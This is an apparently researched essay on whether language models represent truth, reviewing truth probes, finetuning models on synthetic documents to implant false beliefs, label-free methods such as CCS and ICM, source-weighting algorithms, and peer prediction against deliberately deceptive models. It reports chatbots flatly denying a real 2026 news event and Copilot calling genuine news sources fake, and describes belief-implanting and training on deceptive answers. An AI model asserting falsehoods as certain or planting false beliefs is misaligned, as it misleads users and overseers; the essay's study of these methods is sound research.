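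For the internal test, the researchers first trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge questions. After finetuning, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, though less often for egregious errors. For a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model, added 20 subjects they had not trained it on, and searched for a single direction that separated true from false across all of them. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. In this test, shown in the table's last column, the most plausible falsehoods passed as genuine knowledge.

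Detecting a claim this way does not prove that the model disbelieved it. The probe seemed to rely partly on features for hypothetical scenarios, which could be a sign of doubt, but also on a feature for how normal a text is. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting their tone. Models often abandoned the egregious claims when challenged, which is clearer evidence of disbelief.

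The most important result here is that training changed the ordinary truth probe's output. The probe measured what the model had come to treat as true. Training instilled a false claim more easily when the claim conflicted with less of what the model had already learned.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a follow-up post, tested whether implanting a claim also changes belief in related claims, and whether firmly held beliefs resist change. For example, a model that accepts that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet should also consider it more likely that schools have revised their science lessons. The experiments used three of the egregious claims and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and measured belief with a truth probe.

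In the smaller model, belief in such consequences rose for all three claims, but some unrelated beliefs changed as well. Unrelated beliefs were more stable in the larger model, but belief in the consequences rose for only one claim, that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. The larger model's belief in an implanted claim about baking rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but its belief in the claim's consequences did not rise. A model's belief in a claim can therefore change without much change in its other beliefs, which is odd if the model represents the claim as a fact about the world.

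The post also reports that beliefs near 0 or 1 shifted more than those in the middle. This is compatible with the finding that egregious claims stay brittle, because a belief can shift a lot and still end up low. The baking claim, for example, moved a long way but finished below 50%. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, since a belief that starts near zero has far more room to rise than to fall. But that can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated statements showed no such trend.

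The post has weaker evidence that falsehood in the training data makes true and false statements harder for the probe to separate. In the larger model, training on false facts reduced the average gap between the probe's scores for plainly true and plainly false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on polite conversations had no such effect, but training on ordinary mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so some of the reduction may come from any large change of subject rather than from falsehood.

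### Real events that models call false

Favoring plausible claims can also lead a model away from the truth. For claims about events after Llama's training data ended, Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and invented versions in which those events had not happened. Many of the real events were surprising, so the invented versions were more plausible to the model even before finetuning.

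Some chatbots made the same kind of mistake when the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and *WIRED* asked several of them about it within hours. According to Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied that the US had invaded. The version *WIRED* used had training data only up to September 2024. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* also quotes ChatGPT attributing the question to confusion with real events that people describe misleadingly online. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, got it wrong too. Claude and Google's chatbot did not, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

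Most rumours of this kind are false, so it was reasonable for ChatGPT to rate the story as unlikely, but it was wrong to present the story as known to be false. No text from 2024 could show that Maduro was still in power in 2026, so the right answer without a search was "I don't know." A search would have supplied the missing evidence, and Columbia Journalism Review asks why chatbots that can search the web so often don't.

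Showing a model evidence may not correct it if the model also judges the evidence by its plausibility. In *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, posted in May 2026, a user named Coleman described showing Microsoft's Copilot links and screenshots from the *New York Times* and the US defence department. Copilot reportedly responded that the sites were not real and that the department did not now call itself the Department of War, another true but surprising change. One person's account can't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates the danger of judging sources by their plausibility, because a model that rejects every report of a surprising event can never learn that the event happened.

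### What each side can claim

Those who think models track truth can fairly argue that probability and word association do not explain everything. A network that only associated Paris with France would not handle "not" correctly in its middle layers, and the best probes detect errors that sentence probability misses. Sceptics can reply that in nearly all of these tests, the true statements were also the plausible ones. When experimenters separated the two by implanting believable falsehoods, the truth probe classified those falsehoods as true.

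The sceptics' reply gives strong reason to doubt that a probe can certify a statement as true, but weaker reason to doubt that models represent truth at all, since people also come to believe well-supported falsehoods. The evidence best fits the view that models carry a signal for what they have learned to accept as true in the setting the text implies. This signal will usually match the truth on well-documented subjects, but on obscure or recent ones it may be little more than an estimate of what tends to happen.

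A better test would be to train a probe on ordinary facts and then apply it to statements the model has had a good chance to learn, half of them surprising truths and half plausible falsehoods. Researchers would need to check how often each claim and its correction appear in the training text, which is possible for open models such as OLMo. If the probe ranked the surprising truths above the plausible falsehoods even where the falsehoods were more common in that text, neither plausibility nor repetition could explain the result.

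## Can consistency among claims stand in for labels?

Researchers usually fit a truth probe to statements that someone has already labelled true or false. Consistency might make those labels unnecessary, because true claims cannot contradict one another. If Paris is the capital of France, then Lyon is not. A method could try many ways of dividing a set of claims into true and false, and keep the most consistent one. But a person's opinions or the plot of a good novel can also be consistent without being true.

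### A statement and its negation

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues built an early version of this idea, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wrote out each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations for each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that a probe could not simply detect the last word.

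The probe turns the two sets of activations into two probabilities: p(yes), that the version ending in "Yes" is true, and p(no), that the version ending in "No" is true. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the loss

L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Outputting 0.5 both times gives a loss of 0.25, and outputting 1 and 0 gives a loss of zero.

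On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The models are old now, and many of the questions asked about the topic of a text or whether a review was positive. A prompt full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS still scored 83.8 per cent on the same model's activations.

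The loss does not determine which side is "true". Swapping the two probabilities in the example gives a loss of 0.05 again, so a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues reported whichever orientation was more accurate, which requires some labels. They suggest that statements of the form "A and B" could identify the correct orientation without labels, presumably because a conjunction is true less often than either of its parts.

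### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem goes well beyond orientation. Let h be any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with h equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe can set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also zero because the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is therefore zero, the same as for a probe that always identifies the correct answer.

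The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. The probe that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added prominent features to test this. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many CCS probes learned to distinguish the two words perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Two other label-free methods, which look only for the largest differences or clusters in the activations, also sorted the prompts by the added word.

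Opinions are common in real data, unlike stray occurrences of the word "banana". When the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" appeared twice. That is a harder way to explain the results of a subtler version, in which the prompt never stated Alice's view of the text in question. In this version, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answers about companies, and they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights. The other label-free methods mostly gave the right answers.

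Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency checks to have the same weakness. This is plausible because a person's beliefs mostly fit together, and a model can better predict internet text if it represents what supporters of a party or believers in a superstition would say. If it represents their beliefs well, those beliefs will pass tests of negation, implication and most other logical relations about as well as the truth does.

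### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The score is

U = α Σ log P(label i | claim i, all other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions).

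The sum measures mutual predictability, and α sets its weight, usually 20 to 50. If there are four claims and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the sum is about −0.42. Multiplying it by an α of 50 gives a score of about −21. If the model gives each label a probability of only 0.6, the score is about −102. The labels are easier to predict from one another when they follow one idea that the model has already learned, such as "correct arithmetic".

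Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. The contradiction count is meant to prevent this, since two different answers to one sum can't both be right, but each contradiction lowers U by only a point or two. The search therefore repairs contradictions directly. It starts with about eight random labels, picks a claim, and gives it the label the model considers most likely given the rest. If this creates a contradiction, the search relabels the pair in whichever consistent way scores best. It keeps any change that raises U, and keeps a change that lowers U by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being kept at the first step and about 2 per cent after 1,000 steps. The search can therefore undo early mistakes, and even starting from eight wrong labels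 reduced accuracy only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then finetuned Llama 3.1 base models on the labels. These are the accuracies on new examples, in per cent, with CCS for comparison:

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
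| Choosing the better assistant reply | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

The reference labels in the first two rows are the benchmarks' own correct answers. In the last row they come from crowdworkers, one per example, so ICM did better than ordinary human labelling there. It also did better than human annotators at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM and prompting with the correct labels both reached about 80 per cent, while the annotators reached 60. In the largest test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, then used the reward model to score an assistant's replies during training. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, with better scores for chat and safety and worse ones for mathematics and code.

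ICM can only find ideas that the model already has and that the task brings to mind. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because a model's idea of a good poem doesn't depend on whether it mentions the sun. Anthropic, where much of the team worked, adds that long inputs are a problem because the model has to read many labelled examples at once.

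### How much of the success comes from coherence?

Later work makes these results look less impressive. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with the published code. On the assistant replies, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires labels.

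They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. The consistency rule forced two answers to share a label whenever the answer key gave them the same one. Suppose every listed answer to a question about Europe's biggest non-capital city is wrong. The rule then allows only "all true" or "all false", so recognising one absurd answer as false is enough to label the others false too. Some of the 90.9 per cent may therefore come from information in the answer key.

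Much simpler methods did nearly as well on the other two tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues removed the contradictions from the model's first guesses and finetuned on the result, which almost matched training on correct labels. With more than ten times as many examples, though, training on correct labels gained about 10 points, while most of the simple methods gained nothing or collapsed. So contradictions carry useful information on these benchmarks, but the benchmarks are also easy, in that correctness is the most obvious thing for a model to sort by.

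In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods on statements that PolitiFact had rated, chosen so that political leaning was unrelated to accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. On mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points, while changing the punctuation lowered them by less than 5. The methods were also roughly as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about sums. The team used a method that repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples, in place of ICM, which needs more compute. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

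This result should worry anyone who hopes to use consistency on contested subjects, because a political outlook is also a coherent way to label claims, and here it was more prominent than truth.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the information in such methods comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model,

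χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1),

and illustrate it with sauces. Suppose 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The rest never use it, and divide evenly between mustard and something else on burgers, and between ketchup and something else on chips. Ketchup is then the most likely answer for chips taken alone, at 35 per cent. But mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.30, compared with 0.175 for mustard and ketchup, so mayonnaise is the most coherent pair.

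In this theory, searching for coherence brings out patterns the model already learned in pretraining and adds no new facts about the world. The guarantee that Qiu and colleagues prove is strongest when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the correct answers. If a popular myth has shaped the probabilities, coherence will favour the myth. Too much resampling for coherence also lowers accuracy. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, repeated resampling raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 24.9 per cent to an average of 45.9 per cent at each run's best round, but the average had fallen to 35.6 per cent by the end.

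Coherence helped to expose one kind of deception. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, as well as wrong solutions meant to convince. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time. But the honest solutions made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did, as we would expect if the errors differed from problem to problem. Deceptive solutions that all applied one false rule would be much harder to catch this way, since Krestnikov's small models showed no preference for the truth over most coherent false rules.

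### Testing a belief through its neighbours

Consistency among claims can also measure how firmly a model holds a belief, but giving the same answer to one question every time is poor evidence that the belief is stable. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana when asked which Brazilian was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When the prompt contained misleading material, such as other speakers agreeing on Jacob Palis, the model's accuracy on these questions fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

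Xu and colleagues tried asking about the surrounding facts instead, such as Viana's career. They wrote about eight neighbouring questions for each of 2,000 facts and computed

score = p(target) × [p(neighbour 1) × … × p(neighbour m)]^(1/m),

where each p is the share of attempts that gave the correct answer. A model that is always right about the target but right 90 and 40 per cent of the time about two neighbours scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

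They then applied a milder version of the pressure to facts the model had answered perfectly. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 82.4 per cent on the 35 per cent of facts with the highest scores, and to 70.8 per cent on the 35 per cent with the lowest. Three other models showed a similar gap, and the gap did not clearly shrink with size in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

This score isn't a substitute for labels, because computing it requires the correct answer to every question. It could easily be changed to check only whether a model's answers fit one another, but it would then measure how well connected a belief is, whether or not the belief is true. Many of the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted might pass, since they carried over to related tasks and often survived challenge. Xu and colleagues' training method made newly learned facts about twice as resistant to pressure,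 and they note that it could also protect a false belief from correction.

### Training on what a model already accepts

Selecting training data using a model's existing knowledge can work better than taking it from an encyclopedia. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of teaching 7-billion-parameter models to write accurate biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. One was to finetune on Wikipedia text. The other was to have a model write its own texts, split them into single claims, discard the claims that a probe on its activations classified as false, and finetune on the rest.

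The self-filtered text was less accurate than Wikipedia, but training on it worked better in all nine combinations of model and subject. In biographies by Mistral-7B, the share of correct claims was 29.6 per cent before finetuning, 54.9 after training on Wikipedia and 76.6 after training on self-filtered text. Both kinds of training made the biographies much shorter and led the model to decline more than a quarter of the requests, so brevity doesn't explain why the self-filtered text worked better.

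Familiarity probably explains the improvement. Removing the Wikipedia claims that the probe rejected raised the result from 54.9 to 66.9 per cent, even though those claims were presumably true. Training a model to write facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess, whereas training it on familiar claims teaches it to keep to what it has learned. This should reduce guessing, but it doesn't protect against a misconception the model has learned well, because the probe would let it through. The method also needed labels, since the researchers trained each probe on claims that another program had checked against Wikipedia.

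### When coherence is evidence

Philosophers have long asked whether the fact that claims fit together is a reason to believe them. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), treated this as a problem about witnesses and mostly answered no. Coherence supports the truth of a set of reports only if the reports are at least partly independent and each is somewhat reliable on its own.

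A small calculation shows why both conditions matter. One witness reports that a bridge was closed on Monday, and another that the number 12 bus took a detour. Suppose the bus takes a detour exactly when the bridge is closed, which happens on one day in ten. Suppose also that each witness is right 80 per cent of the time. If they report independently, the probability that both reports are true is

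0.1 × 0.8² / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) = 0.64.

The first report alone gives a probability of 0.31 that the bridge was closed, so the fit between the two reports has doubled it. But if the second witness heard the first and made up a detour to match, the probability stays at 0.31. If both witnesses are guessing, it stays at 0.1, however well their stories fit.

Even when both conditions hold, no general measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable. Which set is more probable also depends on how likely the reported claims were to begin with and how reliable the witnesses are.

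ICM satisfies these conditions only in part. A pretrained model is usually somewhat reliable, which may be why the method works on school mathematics. But every label it proposes comes from the same weights, so its judgements of different claims are not independent in the way that reports from separate witnesses can be. If the weights contain a bias, it will make the judgements agree. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar worry in philosophy, where some consider it circular for beliefs to justify each other. ICM scores labels in this way, using each label to help justify the others.

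### A novel that fits together

Agatha Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express* (1934) breaks the independence condition twice. Within the story, the passengers' alibis support one another because the passengers agreed on them in advance, and the detective, Hercule Poirot, has to work out that their consistency is suspicious. The book's times, compartments and clues also fit together because one author arranged them, and an editor probably looked for slips.

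A method that searched only the book for the most consistent set of claims would have no basis for rejecting the claims about Poirot. It might even rate the novel above honest reporting, because newspapers whose reporters worked separately often disagree about the time of an accident or the number of people hurt, while a careful novelist removes such conflicts. Christie also kept much of the real world intact, including the train and the cities on its route, so checking her background facts would make the story look even more credible.

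Adding more text helps in this case. Reviews and encyclopedia entries call Poirot a fictional detective, so "Christie invented Poirot" is consistent with both them and the novel, while "Poirot solved a murder on a train" is consistent only with the novel. The distinction therefore comes from text outside the story. A little-known novel may have no such text, and the invented news events in *FictionalQA* had none by design. Consistency then cannot determine whether the events happened or somebody made them up.

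### What contact with the world adds

Measurements, executed code and predictions checked against later events can break such ties, because the person telling the story does not control the results. A textbook could apply the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c from Krestnikov's experiments on every page without contradicting itself, but a computer evaluating 3 × (2 + 5) would still return 21, not the 11 that the rule gives. Predictions work the same way if someone records them before the event, such as an election, because the author cannot yet adjust the story to fit the outcome.

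A model that learns only from text gets most of this evidence second-hand, as numbers in someone's report. A program's output is therefore stronger evidence if the model's developers ran the program themselves.

Consistency can also extend the support of a few checked facts to other claims. A single question with a known answer is enough to determine which side of a CCS probe means "true", if the probe has found truth at all. But checked facts can separate truth from a rival, such as Alice's opinion, only where the two disagree. In the experiment with Alice and the companies, Farquhar and colleagues used other topics to choose which side of each probe meant "true". Alice was always right on those topics, so this check could not rule out probes that followed her opinion on companies.

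Canavan and colleagues found the same limit with a probe trained on easy labelled facts about which of two numbers is larger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe separated malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUC of 0.87, better than any label-free method when almost all the training commands were safe. Yet on the PolitiFact statements it followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Facts about numbers do not distinguish political leaning from accuracy, because a partisan and a fact-checker agree that 61 is larger than 54.

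Historians face this problem too. Thucydides reports a solar eclipse in the summer of 431 BC, and astronomers' calculations confirm it. That supports his dates for the events around it. It gives much less support to the speeches in the same book, which fit the events just as well, even though he admits he partly composed them.

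## Can agreement among sources stand in for labels?

Agreement among sources is good evidence only if the sources are fairly reliable and at least partly independent. A method that used agreement instead of labels would therefore have to estimate which sources are reliable as well as which claims are true. Knowing either would make the other fairly easy to estimate. Statisticians have had a method for estimating both together since 1979, but it can fail badly when sources copy one another or share a mistake.

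### Weighing votes

Suppose three sources answer a yes/no question, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time says yes. Two sources that are each right 60 per cent of the time say no. If the sources make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives

odds of yes = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4.

The odds are 4 to 1 for yes, although yes lost the vote by two to one.

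If the second "no" merely copies the first, it adds no evidence, so one of the factors of 0.4 / 0.6 drops out and the odds rise to 6 to 1 for "yes". Failing to notice one copy makes little difference here, but failing to notice several can reverse the answer. Six independent "no" answers from such sources would lower the odds to about 0.8 to 1, making "no" slightly more likely. If five of the six were copies, the odds should still be 6 to 1 for "yes".

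### Scoring sources without an answer key

This calculation needs the figures of 90 and 60 per cent, which nobody supplies for ordinary text. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate such figures for doctors who disagree about the same patients when no one knows the right diagnosis. Their method is a loop:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
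2. Score each source by how often it gives the answers that now seem true.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to sources with higher scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the scores stop changing.

With the three sources above and a very large number of questions, the majority vote gives the best source a score of 82 per cent and the other two 76 per cent. At these scores, the two "no" answers still outweigh the single "yes". The next round gives 78 and 70 per cent, and by the sixth round the "yes" slightly outweighs the two "no" answers. After many more rounds, the scores approach the correct values of 90 and 60 per cent.

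The loop can do this because the sources' rates of agreement contain information about their accuracy. If two independent sources are right with probabilities a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and so

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Three sources give three such equations, which is enough to find three accuracies. Here the best source agrees with each of the others 58 per cent of the time, while those two agree with each other only 52 per cent of the time. The only accuracies that fit these rates are 90, 60 and 60 per cent, or their mirror image, 10, 40 and 40 per cent. Ruling out the mirror image requires assuming that sources are usually right more often than wrong.

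### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google applied a version of this loop to web pages. They scored a page by the probability that a fact it states is correct, whereas search engines had mostly used signals such as links, which measure popularity. Sixteen extraction programs had collected 2.8 billion statements from the web, each with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

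Most attributes have many possible wrong values, so in the model a source of accuracy A states the true value with probability A and any particular one of n false values with probability (1 − A)/n. Every source can start with an accuracy of 0.8. If n is 10, a source is 40 times as likely to give the true value as any particular false one. In the team's example, four pages describe Obama as American and two describe him as Kenyan. The first round would favour "American" over "Kenyan" by 40², or 1,600 to 1. Each page's new score is the average probability of the statements on it, so the scores of the two "Kenyan" pages fall, and their other claims count for less in the next round.

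These odds depend on errors being spread across different wrong answers. If everyone who got Obama's nationality wrong said "Kenyan", n would be 1 and the odds would be only 16 to 1. A variant of the model allows for this by using the observed frequencies of wrong values.

The extraction programs also made mistakes, far more often than the pages did. In the Obama example, counting every combination of program and page gives twelve votes for the USA and twelve for Kenya, because two unreliable programs misread several pages. The team's main contribution was to estimate the programs' reliability separately from the pages', so that a page would not lose trust because a program had misread it.

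The system scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers checked by hand 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of the 85 scored high on PageRank, Google's link-based measure. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

The best results still needed some labels. Dong and colleagues cut the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054 by using Freebase, a database of accepted facts, to set the sources' starting scores instead of giving every source the same one. This probably overstates the improvement, since Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to measure the error.

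### Copies and shared mistakes

Some websites take their data from other websites, and Dong and colleagues left the detection of copying across billions of sources as an open problem. The three-source example shows how much damage copying can do. Suppose that one of the weaker sources always copies the other, and the method still treats them as independent:

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate if all are independent | Estimate if the third copies the second |
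|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Third | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Two sources that never disagree with each other look infallible, and the best source looks little better than a coin toss because it often disagrees with them. Copying therefore adds false votes to one question and distorts the scores the method uses for every other question.

Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying. If two independent sources are each right 80 per cent of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong values, they will both give the correct value 64 per cent of the time and the same wrong value only 0.4 per cent of the time. If one copies the other, these figures rise to 80 and 20 per cent. A shared correct answer is therefore only 1.25 times as likely with copying as without it, while a shared mistake is 50 times as likely. Teachers use the same reasoning to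 catch cheating in exams, but they have an answer key. This method has to estimate which answers are mistakes while the copies still distort its estimates.

Sources can also share mistakes without copying one another. Suppose seven of ten health websites repeat the same myths because their writers learned from one old textbook, and the other three correct them. The loop starts with the majority's answers, gives the seven high scores and the three low ones, and becomes more confident with each round. On yes/no questions, the agreement rates would be the same if the seven were right. Adding more websites of the same kind would increase the loop's confidence in the wrong answers.

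### Many weak signs of credibility

The same mathematics can combine signs of credibility within one article. Journalists look at whether an article cites experts, whether its headline is sensational, and whether other outlets have reported the story. None of these signs is decisive, but combining them can produce a probability that the article is false instead of a true/false label.

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision*, had language models judge 18 credibility signals, most of them from a list compiled by a group at the web standards body W3C. For each article, the model answered one question per signal, such as "Does the article make use of sensationalist claims?", and could abstain. A program called Snorkel then estimated each signal's accuracy from how the signals agreed and disagreed, much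 as Dawid and Skene had done for doctors. The method never used labels marking which articles were true.

The results varied greatly between the two sets of news articles. On articles about the war in Syria, the best version was right 55.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent for calling every article false. On articles about pro-Kremlin disinformation, the combined signals from GPT-3.5-Turbo were right 77 per cent of the time, no better than calling every article true. But a text classifier trained on the resulting labels reached 99.3 per cent.

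Leite and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5-Turbo might have seen these articles in training. The classifier may also have learned to recognise publishers. The false articles came from pro-Kremlin outlets, and the true ones were pages that fact-checkers had cited against them, so the classifier could have told the two groups apart by style or subject.

A later version, *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, used 19 signals, a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 and four other datasets. The signals scored an average of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for asking the same model directly whether an article contained misinformation. A classifier trained on human labels scored 0.89. But when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, that classifier fell to 0.46, while the signals still scored 0.75.

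The first version assumed that signals were independent of one another among true articles and among false ones. But a sensational article is usually emotional as well, so one feature of the prose can be counted twice, as happens when one source copies another. The later version allows for correlated signals.

The method can still miss a falsehood that is calm and well written. It missed about a third of the false articles. Those triggered only 0.9 signals on average, compared with 7.6 for the ones it caught. Most of the signals measure how an article is written, which a careful liar can control. Coverage by other reputable outlets is harder to fake, but the model had to judge from memory whether that coverage existed.

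A publisher's reputation is a sign of truth that takes less work to collect. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) compared detectors trained on labels for individual articles with one trained on ratings of whole publishers. A detector trained on a dataset whose true articles all came from Reuters scored 0.999 on more articles from that dataset but only 0.354 and 0.224 on two others, probably because it had learned to recognise Reuters. The detector trained on ratings of publishers, using a collection that covered 261 news sources, scored between 0.60 and 0.96 on the same three datasets. Rough ratings of many publishers can therefore be more useful than careful labels on a narrow set of articles. This advantage may not last, since the detector's score on articles rated in the same way fell from 0.79 to 0.61 when it was tested on the next year's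 collection.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Agreement can also serve as a reward in training. Rewarding a model whenever it matches the majority would teach it to give popular answers. Economists developed another method, peer prediction, to get honest reports from people when nobody can check the reports. It instead rewards an answer for being informative, meaning that it makes someone else's answer easier to predict.

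Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used this method to score language models. One model's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a third model, called the expert, predicts the target. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If seeing the source raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the source scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability falls to 0.1, the source scores about -0.7. A vague or obvious answer scores almost zero. A correct answer can also help predict a wrong one, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

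Qiu, Carroll and Allen first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. Even with an expert of only 135 million parameters, this method worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In other tests, direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

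The mathematical guarantee is that if everyone else reports honestly, a participant can expect to do best by reporting its own answer honestly too, even if that answer is false. A model that believes a myth should therefore report it, which will help the expert predict the answers of other models that learned the myth from the same web pages. The guarantee also assumes that participants and experts share the same background expectations, although a second theorem relaxes this for large, varied groups. Neither theorem covers participants that collude. In the training experiment, only one of four copies of the same model was told to deceive, so the majority was honest from the start.

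*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a group of models' conclusion as the reference for training. Several different models answer a question in turn, and the last answer serves as the group's conclusion. Each earlier answer gets a score for how well it predicts that conclusion, and the scores determine how strongly the models learn from their answers. Different models may correct one another's mistakes, but if they share a mistake, the conclusion will contain it and training could reinforce it.

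### Which source wins when documents conflict?

Chatbots that search the web have to weigh sources when their search results disagree. They start with whatever trust in sources they learned during training, but they can also compare how many documents support each claim.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters handle such conflicts. They used invented people, buildings and organisations from another team's earlier dataset, so the models could not already know the answers. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, and named an invented source for each table. They measured how much the source names changed the probability of each answer.

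Every model preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Most favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and social media accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, even when the prompt contained no sources and no reason to prefer either answer.

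Repetition outweighed authority. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

| Evidence against the government agency | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

In the last two cases, every model switched to the social media claim. A second user should add evidence if the two users are independent, and showing one user's table again should add none. Yet a second table made a large difference even when it came from the same user, and naming a second user without adding a table made little difference.

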